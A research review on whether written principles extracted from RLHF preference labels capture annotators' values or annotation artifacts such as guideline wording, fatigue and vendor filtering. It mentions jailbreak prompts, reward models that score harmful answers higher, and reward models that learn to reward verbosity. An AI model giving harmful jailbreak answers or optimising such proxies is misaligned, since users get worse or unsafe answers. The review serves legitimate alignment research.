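# Do principles extracted from preference labels reflect annotators' values or artifacts of annotation?

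## How preference labels are collected and turned into written principles

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude begins as a language model, a program that has learned to continue text. Developers turn it into an assistant partly by asking people which of its answers they prefer. Usually a person, called an annotator, sees a prompt (the user's message) and two answers from a model, and picks one. The recorded choice is a preference label. Developers collect these labels in large numbers. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) notes that Meta used over a million of them for its Llama 2 model and disclosed little else about them.

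A million preference labels are too many for a person to read and summarize, so researchers have built methods that compress a set of labels into a short list of written rules, such as "select the more polite answer". Each rule is called a principle, and the list is called a constitution. A constitution may sometimes describe what the annotators care about, but it can also describe annotation artifacts, which are regularities that come from how developers collected the labels and have nothing to do with what annotators care about. The wording of a principle does not always show which of the two it describes.

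### One label from start to finish

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic gathered the dataset that other researchers call HH-RLHF. A crowdworker from Mechanical Turk, which pays by the task, or Upwork, which can pay by the hour, writes a message to the model in a chat window. Suppose she asks how to introduce a new dog to the family cat, an example from Anthropic's instructions. The model returns two answers. One claims that 70% of owners with several pets have this trouble and that feeding the animals together always solves it. The other recommends a slow introduction, a safe space for each animal and a vet if things go badly. She picks one and marks how strongly she prefers it. The conversation then continues, typically with about four such comparisons in total.

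Before she picks an answer, the annotator has seen written instructions on how to judge. Bai and colleagues write that they largely left it to the crowdworkers to decide what counts as helpful or harmless, but the longer version of the instructions is more directive than that suggests. It tells annotators to distrust statistics and web links, never to reward a falsehood, and to favour humility on sensitive questions. It also covers the dog and cat example, criticising the answer with the invented statistic and approving the cautious one. So if the annotator picks the cautious answer, she may value honesty, be following the instructions, or both, and the stored label is the same in each case.

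In a second version of the task, annotators tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour (red-teaming) and were told to pick the *more harmful* answer. Someone who saw their picks but not the instruction would conclude that the annotators themselves favoured harmful answers.

Anthropic dealt with its annotators directly. Other developers go through a vendor, a company that recruits and manages annotators. Nvidia hired about 1,000 people through the vendor Scale AI for its HelpSteer2 dataset. The two companies clarified the guideline for awkward cases as the work went on, and Scale AI removed annotations from people who often disagreed with others. Where up to five people had scored an answer, only the three annotations closest to each other were kept. The filters discarded about half of all annotations. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement about helpfulness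 rose from 0.465 to 0.706, and then to 0.791 after Nvidia dropped the pairs on which annotators still differed widely. Some of that gain presumably reflects the clearer guideline, but some comes from the filtering itself, since removing dissent raises agreement whatever the annotators think. Wang and colleagues allow that annotators can differ because of personal preference as well as misunderstanding.

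Anthropic instead chose its regular workers by the quality of their writing, without screening them for agreement. It kept a comparison only if the annotator had expressed more than the weakest available preference, so the data excluded near-indifferent judgments.

### From labels to a reward model

Developers then pool the labels. When several annotators have judged the same pair, developers usually take the majority vote (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Diverging Preferences*). In HH-RLHF, each pair has a single annotator, and every label counts equally. Developers use the pooled labels to train a reward model, a language model altered to output a score for an answer instead of more text.

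Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A)\, -\, r(x,B))}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, and *A* and *B* are the two answers. *A* ≻ *B* means that an annotator prefers *A* to *B*, and *P* is the probability of that preference. The reward *r*(*x*, *A*) is the score that the reward model gives to answer *A*, and *e* is about 2.718. If both answers have the same reward, the probability is 50%. If *A*'s reward is higher by 1, the probability is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the probability is 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log *P*(chosen ≻ rejected) over all labels. The developer can then train the assistant to write answers that earn high rewards, which is called reinforcement learning from human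 feedback (RLHF).

The formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Adding 10 to both changes nothing, so scores on different prompts cannot be compared. More importantly, the formula represents how often people prefer *A* but not why. If three out of four annotators pick *A*, a reward lead of about 1.1 reproduces that 75%. The lead is the same whether three people firmly prefer *A* and the fourth firmly prefers *B*, or all four are wavering and each would pick *A* three times in four. Majority vote discards even the 75% and records only the label *A*.

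### From labels to principles

A reward model predicts annotators' picks without explaining them. Extracting principles is an attempt to explain them. A language model reads pairs of answers with the annotators' picks and proposes, in plain words, what separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) treats this task as compression, where the goal is to find a short list of principles from which a language model can reproduce as many of the original labels as possible.

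| Question | Answer the annotator chose | Answer the annotator passed over |
|---|---|---|
| How do I get red wine out of a silk shirt? | I can't see the care label, so test cold water on a hidden seam first, or ask a dry cleaner. | Use bleach. |
| Will it rain in Leeds on Saturday? | I have no live weather data. The national forecast will tell you, and it gets more reliable from Thursday. | Yes, all day. |
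| Is this mole dangerous? | I can't judge a mole from a description. A change in size or colour is a good reason to see a doctor. | No, it's harmless. |

A language model might well propose "select the answer that admits the limits of its knowledge", which fits all three labels. But "select the longer answer" and "select the answer that sends the user to someone else" fit them too. More data helps only if it includes pairs that separate these features, such as a long, falsely confident answer against a short, modest one. Findeis and colleagues concede that compressing labels into principles loses information and that other constitutions may fit the same labels. Even if the rule about limits still fit after a thousand more pairs, the annotators might have had a guideline that asked for humility. The rule would then predict their choices very well without showing whether it came from their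 own values or from the guideline.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) take a different approach in *What's In My Human Feedback?* They first list the features on which paired answers differ, without looking at the labels, and call these the dataset's measurable preferences. They then test which of these features predict the annotators' picks, and call those the expressed preferences. In the toy example, a preference about length is measurable because the answers differ in length, but a taste for jokes is not, because none of the six answers contains a joke. Adding more annotators would not reveal it. Movva and colleagues also warn that an expressed preference is a correlation, so the feature may not be the reason for the annotator's choice.

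### What the principles are for

Developers can use the extracted principles to audit preference data. Movva and colleagues found that visitors to the website Chatbot Arena tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. They relabelled the harmful examples and got a safer reward model. This kind of repair depends on telling real preferences from artifacts, because a developer who confuses them will either remove something people wanted or keep an artifact and defend it as what users want.

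Language models can also use principles to judge answers that no annotator has seen. Findeis and colleagues drew constitutions from 65 labelled pairs and had language models apply them to new pairs, which is far cheaper than hiring people again. They also suggest personal constitutions, which would fit a model to one user. But any misreading of the original labels carries over to the new judgments. If annotators picked long answers because length was easy to spot, and the extracted rule is "select the more thorough answer", a judge using that rule will keep rewarding length as if it were thoroughness.

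Artifacts in extracted principles matter even more when the principles are used to train an assistant. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced a method that trains an assistant on feedback from a language model, which follows a list of principles written by people. If a developer extracts the principles from labels instead, an artifact that was only a tendency in noisy data becomes an explicit instruction that the assistant learns to satisfy.

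### The datasets

The same nine datasets recur throughout the evidence, and they have less in common than the word "preference" implies. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) deliberately gave participants no definition of a good answer. The instructions for Meta's Community Alignment dataset go further and tell annotators to ignore what the company might value (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*).

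Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, has no hired annotators. Visitors type whatever they like and vote between two anonymous models (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The platform decides which two models to compare, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) stresses. By the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the site had gathered more than 3 million votes. Its operators also use the Bradley-Terry formula, but they use it to give each model one score and rank the models.

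AlpacaEval, a leaderboard for language models, takes its human labels from *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a project to simulate human feedback cheaply. Two people labelling the same item in that project agreed about 66% of the time. For PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, Movva and colleagues analysed a release that merges several attributes into one binary choice. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked participants to rate requests without seeing any answers, so its data are not strictly preference labels. We include it because every participant rated every request, which makes it possible to study individuals.

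| Dataset | Who labelled, and how many | The task | Who made the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | US crowdworkers: about 30 regulars and an occasional group | Pick the more helpful and honest answer or, in red-teaming, the more harmful one | Anthropic's models, mostly of 52 billion parameters |
| PRISM | 1,500 people from the recruitment site Prolific, born in 75 countries | Rate each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" | 21 models from several developers |
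| Chatbot Arena (LMArena) | Website visitors: about 90,000 by January 2024, with some 240,000 votes | Vote for the better answer, "tie" or "both are bad" | More than 50 models by the same date |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 people in five countries, through a vendor | Pick the best of four answers by personal opinion alone | Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct |
| AlpacaEval | Crowdworkers, four for each of 648 pairs | Pick the better answer | Instruction-following language models |
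| MultiPref | Four annotators for each of about 10,000 pairs | Pick an answer or call a tie, and say whether the preference is slight or significant | Language models |
| HelpSteer2 | About 1,000 US annotators, through Scale AI | Score two answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity | Nvidia's models (86%), Mixtral (8%), human writers (6%) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Human annotators | Judge pairs on several attributes | Language models |
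| PluriHarms | 100 people from Prolific | Rate 150 requests for harm, from 0 to 100 | No answers; DeepSeek-V3 wrote the requests |

The number of people who annotated HH-RLHF is unclear. Chiang and colleagues list 143, and the Community Alignment paper lists 115. Both numbers match Anthropic's demographic survey, which 115 general workers and 28 regulars answered. Bai and colleagues give no total, but they report that at an early stage roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data, so for much of the dataset the effective number of annotators is well below either figure.

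### The suspected artifacts

At least six features of this process could create patterns in the labels or the rules that do not come from the annotators' values.

- Guideline wording: annotators whose instructions warn against statistics will reject answers with statistics, whatever their own taste.
- Fatigue: a tired annotator may fall back on quick cues such as length or layout, and Kirk and colleagues capped PRISM's answers at 50 words partly to spare people.
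- Vendor instructions: a vendor that removes habitual dissenters gives everyone else a reason to guess what the majority will say.
- A skewed annotator pool: if 20 people supply most of the labels, a principle may describe those 20.
- The choice of answers shown: if no answer to a grieving user mentions faith, the labels cannot show that anyone wanted it to.
- The extracting model's own habits: a language model may reach for stock words such as "clear" or "helpful" and miss the feature that drove the picks.

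Even if all six were fixed, an annotator might have no value for the label to reflect. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on sixty years of survey research to argue that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion (a non-attitude) or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind (a constructed preference). They accept that when one answer is plainly better than the other, the pick probably reflects a stable preference. They worry about value-laden and ambiguous cases, such as political neutrality, emotional support or controversial advice.

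## Theory: what choices can and cannot reveal about reasons

Calling a regularity in the labels an artifact implies that something went wrong, but whether it did depends on the job the developer gave the annotators, which developers seldom spell out. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possibilities. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to look at, so that a good label is the one a designer would have given. They may provide evidence about something the designers don't know, either a fact (is this dose correct?) or a community's views (would people find this joke offensive?). Or they may have the authority, as a representative sample of the public, to decide how the model should behave, which gives the designers reason to comply even where they disagree.

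Take annotators who reject answers with statistics only because Anthropic's guideline told them to. Under extension, the guideline has done its work. Under authority, the same labels are worthless as a verdict, because the designers have fed their own opinion to people whose independence was the whole point. Applied to four of the suspected artifacts, Coyne's distinction gives roughly these results:

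| Regularity | Extension | Evidence about facts | Evidence about a community's views | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators follow the guideline's wording | Success | Useful if the wording helps them spot errors | Contamination | Contamination |
| The vendor removes people who often disagree | Acceptable | Defensible, since agreement can be a sign of accuracy | Contamination | Contamination |
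| The annotators are unlike the public | Harmless if they judge as the designers would | Harmful if the missing people know something relevant | Contamination | Contamination |
| Tired annotators pick the longer answer | Contamination | Contamination | Contamination | Contamination |

Fatigue is the only factor that counts as a fault in every column. Whether each of the others is a value or an artifact depends on the annotators' role. Asking whether principles reflect *annotators'* values in effect assumes one of the last two columns, because under extension a perfect constitution would describe the designers.

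Real projects mix the roles. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), an early assistant trained on preference labels, is a fairly clear case of extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning it to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and they used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft threshold for choosing annotators. Coyne classifies HH-RLHF as evidence because Anthropic gave its crowdworkers latitude. But Anthropic also discussed hard cases with them in a Slack channel, which Coyne thinks diluted their judgment with the company's. Anthropic's detailed instructions tend to have the same effect.

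Vague instructions make this worse. Given only "be helpful, truthful and harmless", one annotator may try to guess company policy, another may consult her own conscience, and a third may imagine what most people would say. Coyne calls this mixture fragmentation. He also argues that different questions call for different roles: evidence for drug doses, extension for the assistant's tone, and authority for whether it should take sides in a political controversy. If he is right, a constitution that contains "give correct doses", "sound cheerful" and "stay neutral on elections" needs a separate standard for each rule.

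### When two rules fit almost the same labels

Even if the role is settled and the aim is to learn the annotators' own reasons, those reasons are hard to infer because two answers usually differ in many ways at once. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People would usually assume she liked the small classes, not that she chose Brown because it comes first in the alphabet, but her choice is equally consistent with both explanations. A reward model built on the Bradley-Terry formula lacks the background knowledge to rule out the alphabetical explanation, so it treats every difference it can represent as a possible cause.

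Accuracy and length are a more realistic pair. Suppose that in 90 of 100 pairs of answers, the more accurate answer is also the longer one. An annotator tries to pick the more accurate answer but errs at random on 20% of pairs. The table shows how many of her labels each rule should match, on average.

| Kind of pair | Pairs | "Prefer the accurate answer" | "Prefer the longer answer" |
|---|---|---|---|
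| The accurate answer is longer | 90 | 72 | 72 |
| The accurate answer is shorter | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| All pairs | 100 | 80 | 74 |

The length rule matches 74 labels, although length played no part in her decisions. It scores six fewer than the accuracy rule, entirely because of the ten pairs on which the two rules disagree. In about 3% of such samples, the length rule will equal or beat the accuracy rule. If the rules disagreed on only two of the hundred pairs, the expected scores would be 80 for the accuracy rule and 78.8 for the length rule, and the length rule would equal or beat the accuracy rule 36% of the time. Adding more pairs on which the rules agree would not change these odds.

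The calculation also assumes that her errors are random. Suppose instead that long answers sway her, and she picks the longer answer in six of the ten pairs where length and accuracy conflict. Her labels for the other 90 pairs stay the same. The accuracy rule now matches 76 labels and the length rule 78, so a method that ranks rules by how many labels they reproduce will put length first. She still cares about accuracy, and would presumably change her picks if someone pointed out the false claims in the long answers. Interpreting her labels correctly requires knowing how she makes mistakes as well as what she wants.

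### The inversion problem

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) names this difficulty. An algorithm learns to predict people's behaviour, but its makers hope to learn about those people's mental states, such as what they want or know. Inferring the mental state from the behaviour is the inversion. The paper opens with an imaginary "smart pantry" that restocks itself based on what its owner eats. She has a weakness for Doritos and used to buy only small bags. Because she finishes whatever is there, the pantry orders larger ones. It predicts what she will eat very accurately but stocks her kitchen in a way she does not want.

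Better prediction does not close the gap, because the predictions are already right about the behaviour. In baseball, for example, the rulebook defines the strike zone as a rectangle, but umpires call an irregular oval that is shorter and wider. An algorithm trained on their calls would learn the oval, and more calls would only make it match the oval more exactly. The error can be seen by comparing the calls with the rulebook, but preference labels on matters of taste or politics have no rulebook to be compared with.

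Medicine is closer to annotation work. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research suggesting that radiologists make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start. An algorithm trained on their diagnoses also learns from the ones they made while tired, and to the best of Kleinberg and colleagues' knowledge, developers typically do not record how long the radiologist had been working. Preference labels without timestamps also lack the information needed to work out how long the annotator had been working.

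Still, inversion is sometimes partly possible. An audit of Facebook found that its Feed, which ranks posts by predicted engagement, placed posts by friends of another race or religion lower. When the researchers asked users which posts they wanted to see, they valued posts from both groups of friends about equally. Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends, where people choose more slowly, did not show the pattern, and in a laboratory experiment time pressure appeared to increase the bias. Comparing quick and slow choices thus gave some idea of which part of the behaviour was reflex. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest collecting careful judgments for a small sample and using them to correct the larger one. They concede that the corrected data would be "less biased" but would still not fully reflect what people want.

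### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of the problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*). Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. To prove it, they choose the planner that produces the behaviour no matter what the person wants. More observation cannot help, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

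The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and find that it does not rescue the inference. "She wants nothing and just behaves like this" is about as short as an explanation can be. Worse, every explanation has a mirror image. Define the opposite planner by −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then

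$$-p(-R) = p(R),$$

so a person with the opposite wants and the opposite planner behaves identically, and the two explanations are about equally simple.

The annotator above has such a double, who values *inaccuracy* and errs on 80% of pairs. The two annotators' labels follow the same pattern on every kind of pair. This ambiguity doesn't show in the Bradley-Terry formula, which assumes that people tend to choose what they value. Economists often multiply the reward difference by a factor β that represents how reliably someone chooses. With β included, reversing the sign of both β and the rewards leaves every probability unchanged. Anthropic's red-teaming labels come close to this mirror case, though it sounds absurd for an ordinary annotator.

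The argument is less secure where Armstrong and Mindermann claim that the explanation a sensible person would accept is much more complex than the empty ones, because they offer reasons and a conjecture but no proof. One could object that the same reasoning would count against physics, where "the laws are that exactly these events happen" also fits all the data, yet physicists have not given up on simplicity. But the mirror-image result does not need the conjecture, and the comparison with physics is not fully reassuring. Anyone who presents a constitution as a statement of values is making a claim about how behaviour divides into wants and errors, which can be ignored if the aim is only to predict labels.

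### Which assumptions narrow the options

People often agree in their guesses about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions do not come from observation. According to *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022), a person's behaviour reveals her preferences to an observer who knows enough about her irrationality. The disagreement is about where to get that knowledge.

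Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose starting from resource rationality, the assumption that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. In the example, checking a claim takes more effort than seeing which answer is longer. A hurried annotator who values accuracy would therefore tend to favour longer answers, mainly on pairs that are hard to check, and less so when she has time. The double who wants inaccuracy and fails 80% of the time saves no effort by failing, so the assumption makes her an unlikely explanation. The assumption also gives a reason to trust slow judgments more than quick ones, and researchers could test it on labels that include response times.

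This is probably the best reply available, but it is more a research programme than a solution. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say only that it "may" avoid the problem, and Armstrong and Mindermann had considered the idea and thought it extremely difficult to carry out. A wrong assumption can also lead to serious errors. *Human irrationality* (2021), which analyses how different biases affect the inference of rewards, found that assuming a biased person was rational could give a worse estimate than ignoring her behaviour and keeping one's initial guess. With a correct model of the bias, her mistakes became informative, because they too depended on what she wanted.

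Using a language model to explain choices introduces further assumptions, because the model tends to give the kind of reason a person would give. This can improve predictions, as Wojtowicz and colleagues found when they restricted a preference model to dimensions that a language model had named. In extracting principles, the same tendency excludes implausible candidates such as alphabetical order, but it can also misrepresent an annotator's reasons. If an annotator chose by length, the model may still write "accuracy" because that sounds like a more plausible reason.

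Even a genuine, error-free preference does not fully reveal the reason behind it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept because it only ranks one option above another. People construct it from richer ideas such as honesty, humour or health, and how they weigh these depends on the context. Sometimes one answer is kinder and the other franker, and the annotator finds neither better nor the two equal, but a form with only two buttons still produces a label.

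*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) examines the discretion that stated principles leave to the people applying them. "Be helpful" and "avoid harm" can favour different answers, and in some cases neither principle favours either answer. The annotator then has to use discretion, and the label alone does not record how she used it. A constitution that lists both principles may be correct and still omit what decided the hard cases.

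### What pooling removes and what it keeps

Developers collect many labels partly in the hope that mistakes will cancel out, and some do. Suppose that everyone prefers answer *A* to answer *B*, but each annotator independently presses the wrong button 20% of the time. The majority among five annotators is wrong about 6% of the time, and the majority among 25 is wrong less than one time in a thousand. As more annotators are added, the share who pick *A* settles at 80%, which understates the preference for *A*, but the majority choice is almost always correct.

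A push that all annotators share behaves differently. Suppose that people are evenly split between two answers, and that something about the task (a sentence in the guideline, say, or the layout of the page) moves the probability of picking *A* from 50% to 55%. The standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the value it is settling on, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{n}}$$

for *n* independent labels. With 1,000 labels it is about 1.6 percentage points, and with 100,000 about 0.16. The usual 95% interval shrinks from roughly 52–58% to 54.7–55.3%. The estimate settles on 55%, and the developer becomes more and more certain of a preference that the annotators do not have.

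Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, write the general case as

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta,$$

where *p*₀ is the undisturbed probability of picking *A*, *f* is the share of labels that the disturbance affects, and δ is how far it moves them. A ten-point push on half the labels gives the same five points as above. The number of labels does not appear in the formula. They derived it for their own hypothesis, so far untested, that stress alters annotators' picks, but the algebra is the same for any shared cause.

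Annotators who work for one vendor under one set of conditions may also make similar errors. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide only as much information as about 48 independent annotators. In the example, the standard error would then be about 7 points, not the 1.6 the developer believes. This added uncertainty is a separate problem from the shared push, which moves the estimate's centre, and either can occur without the other.

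Training can amplify a small bias in the labels. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if annotators choose one of two equally good answers 55% of the time, that answer gets a reward lead of 0.2. In the idealised account of training that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use, a lead of Δ*r* multiplies the odds that the assistant gives the favoured answer by *e*^(Δ*r*/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. With λ at 0.1, a lead of 0.2 multiplies the odds by about seven. How closely real training follows this formula has to be tested.

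The labels alone cannot show whether an annotation artifact has pushed choices towards *A*. A population that really favours *A* by 55 to 45 would produce the same data, and a push in one direction can even raise agreement between annotators. Detecting the push requires collecting labels again with the suspected cause removed.

### When annotators apply different criteria

So far every annotator has wanted the same thing, or had the same push applied. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when they differ in ways that the reward model cannot see. They call anything that affects the labels but never reaches the model hidden context. It includes who the annotator is, which instruction she had, the day of the week and her momentary slips. They prove that a reward model trained in the usual way then ranks answers by their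 Borda count, after a voting rule that gives a candidate points for every rival a voter ranks lower:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

Here 𝒜 is the set of possible answers, |𝒜| is their number, and *P*(*a* ≻ *b*) is the share of labels that favour *a* over *b*. The Borda count of *a* is the average of *P*(*a* ≻ *b*) over the other answers *b*.

Suppose annotators compare three answers. *A* is accurate and curt, *B* is kind and mostly right, and *C* is polite and wrong. Sixty annotators judge by accuracy and rank them *A*, *B*, *C*. Forty judge by warmth and rank them *B*, *C*, *A*. *A* wins 60% of the labels against each of the other answers. *B* wins 40% against *A* and 100% against *C*, an average of 70%, so it receives the highest reward. The fitted formula gives *B* about a 58% chance of being preferred to *A*, although 60% of annotators prefer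 *A*. The principle "balance accuracy with warmth" would describe the reward model's top-scoring answer fairly well, even though none of the hundred annotators follows that principle.

Annotators can also gain from voting tactically under a Borda count. If the accuracy group claimed to prefer *C* to *B*, *A* would come first, and the data would contain a preference nobody has for a wrong answer. Paid annotators who see one pair at a time could hardly plan this. The theorem assumes unlimited labels and equally frequent comparison of all pairs, but most real datasets have only one or a few pairs per prompt. It therefore describes a tendency of the method more than any particular reward model.

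Pooling labels also loses information about how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants that can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. If 80% of users are well off and find the information a slight nuisance, while for the other 20% it decides whether they can afford college, four labels in five go against mentioning it, and the reward model learns to favour leaving it out. The labels would be the same if the poorer students had only a slight preference for hearing about it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only such comparisons can always recover the average benefit. They also prove that the ranking is correct if the hidden differences scatter people's valuations of every answer in the same way, independently and without unusual distortions. Those conditions fit careless labelling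 errors better than disagreements between groups of people.

They tested the idea on HH-RLHF, where about half the labels reward helpfulness and half harmlessness, and the combined data do not record which is which. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then used the models to score pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts written to trick an assistant into harmful behaviour. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of cases and the harmlessness model in 3.7%, though the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The combined model scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of cases, a compromise that was not part of either instruction to annotators.

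The same team built a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single score. From the ranges they calculated how much of the variation in scores the answers themselves explain, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one version of the method, this was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined. So mixed criteria can be detected even when the model has no information about them. But a low figure does not identify the cause, because differences in values, differences in instructions and plain noise all count as hidden context and all lower it. Anthropic had recorded which task each label came from, so the researchers could separate the two halves and check. A developer without such records can learn that something is missing from the data, but not whether it is a value or an artifact.

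## Reconstruction tests: whether extracted principles can reproduce the labels

One way to test a constitution is to hide some of the labels and measure the share it predicts correctly, called its reconstruction accuracy. A constitution that does no better than chance does not describe the annotators' choices, whatever caused them. A good score is harder to interpret, because the principles usually have to be applied by a language model, whose own biases can affect the predictions.

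### The algorithm

Findeis and colleagues define the goal as

$$\arg\max_{c}\ \mathrm{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big)\quad \text{subject to}\quad |c|\le n$$

Here *c* is a constitution and |*c*| is the number of principles in it, which can be at most *n* (five in most of the tests). The original labels are *p*ₒ, and *p*_M(*c*) are the picks that a language model *M* makes with the constitution in its prompt. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two match, and the formula has no term for the annotators' reasons.

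Nobody can search every possible list of English sentences, so their algorithm, Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI), looks for a good list in five steps:

1. Generate: a language model sees one pair at a time, with the annotator's pick marked, and proposes rules of at most ten words that might explain it.
2. Cluster: the algorithm converts each rule into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding) and groups rules with similar numbers.
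3. Subsample: it keeps one rule from each group, at random, to remove near-duplicates.
4. Test: a language model applies each remaining rule to every training pair and answers "A", "B" or "not relevant".
5. Filter: the algorithm drops rules that do not help to predict the labels, and by default also those relevant to under 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by matches minus misses and keeps the top *n*.

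Findeis and colleagues set the filter's threshold to exclude rules too specific to generalise, which is reasonable, but it favours features on which nearly all answers differ, such as length and layout. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, and "select the longer answer" applies to all of them and matches 550 labels. Its net score is 100 (550 matches minus 450 mismatches). "Select the answer that sends a user with chest pain to a doctor" applies to 20 pairs and matches all 20 labels. The algorithm drops this rule because 2% of pairs is below the threshold. Even without the threshold, the rule's net score of 20 would rank it far below the length rule, although it matches every label where it applies and the length rule matches only 55%.

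### Planted rules and reversed labels

To test whether the method can recover known rules, Findeis and colleagues built three sets of 30 pairs and planted three rules in each set. The first set used rules on which a language model should have no strong bias: preferring cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. The second used rules that almost anyone would accept, such as preferring truthful answers over false ones. The third reversed the second set's labels, so that false, useless and rude answers were labeled as preferred.

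They then turned to real labels from AlpacaEval, taking the majority choice of four annotators on each pair. They extracted constitutions from 65 pairs and tested them on another 65, once with the true labels and once with every label reversed. The table compares a language-model judge with and without a constitution. The last column shows what the judge would score if all the picks it made without a constitution were reversed.

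| Labels | Judge | No constitution | With constitution | No constitution, picks reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, neutral rules | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 38% | 87% | 62% |
| Planted, acceptable rules | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 100% | 92% | 0% |
| Planted, reversed | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| AlpacaEval, true | GPT-4o | 73% | 68% | 28% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | GPT-4o | 27% | 66% | 72% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36% | 39% | 67% |

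The planted tests scored each constitution on the same 30 pairs that produced it, so they show that the method can summarise labels but not that the summary would hold for new labels. The AlpacaEval tests used new pairs. When Findeis and colleagues repeated the reversed test with GPT-4o on 324 training and 324 test pairs, the constitution raised agreement from 34% to 61%.

The researchers created the reversed preferences by flipping a column of data, so no annotator held them. The method still turned them into principles such as "select the response that contains incorrect or nonsensical logic". Its principles fit the labels regardless of what produced those labels. If a guideline or a vendor's filter had produced an equally broad pattern, the procedure would not identify the resulting principle as an artifact.

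The neutral set contains a second example, apparently accidental, of principles following the labels rather than the stated intention of the people who made them. Findeis and colleagues give the planted colour rule as green over blue, but two of the three constitutions they print for this set favour blue. The best one matched 97% of the labels, which would have been impossible with the colour rule backwards, because ten of the 30 pairs were about colour. The labels must therefore have favoured blue. The mismatch with the stated rule presumably came from a mistake in preparing the data or in describing it.

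Findeis and colleagues warn that a principle's success does not show that any annotator used it, and their software displays this warning whenever it generates a constitution. They argue that the result is still useful for an audit. If labels can be interpreted as rewarding verbosity, a reward model may learn to reward it too, even if no annotator consciously wanted long answers.

### How much of the score belongs to the judge

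On the true AlpacaEval labels, GPT-4o did slightly better without a constitution than with one. Its developer had already trained it on similar human preferences, so a score of 68% is weak evidence that the principles are right. The prompt told GPT-4o to choose at random where no rule applied, but Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that it also fills gaps with what it has learned about people's preferences.

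Reversed labels are a stricter test because they mostly contradict the judge's default preferences. The constitution raised the judge's agreement with these labels from 27% to 66%, but reversing the picks it made without a constitution would have scored 72%. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few perverse principles may give the model an "opposite persona" that prefers worse answers in general, including on pairs that the principles do not cover. If so, the increase shows that the constitution conveyed the direction of the labels, but it is much weaker evidence for the individual principles.

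As a control, Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, gave the judge an irrelevant constitution, with rules such as preferring cats to dogs, and had it predict real harmlessness labels from HH-RLHF. It matched 57% of them. With constitutions extracted from those labels, it matched about 61%, only about four points more.

In a test with five planted rules from Anthropic's constitution, the extracted principles scored 92% and irrelevant principles scored 62.5%. Extraction can therefore work well when a known rule separates the answers cleanly. Henneking and Beger note that the two answers in an HH-RLHF pair often differ so subtly that even people struggle to guess which one the annotator chose.

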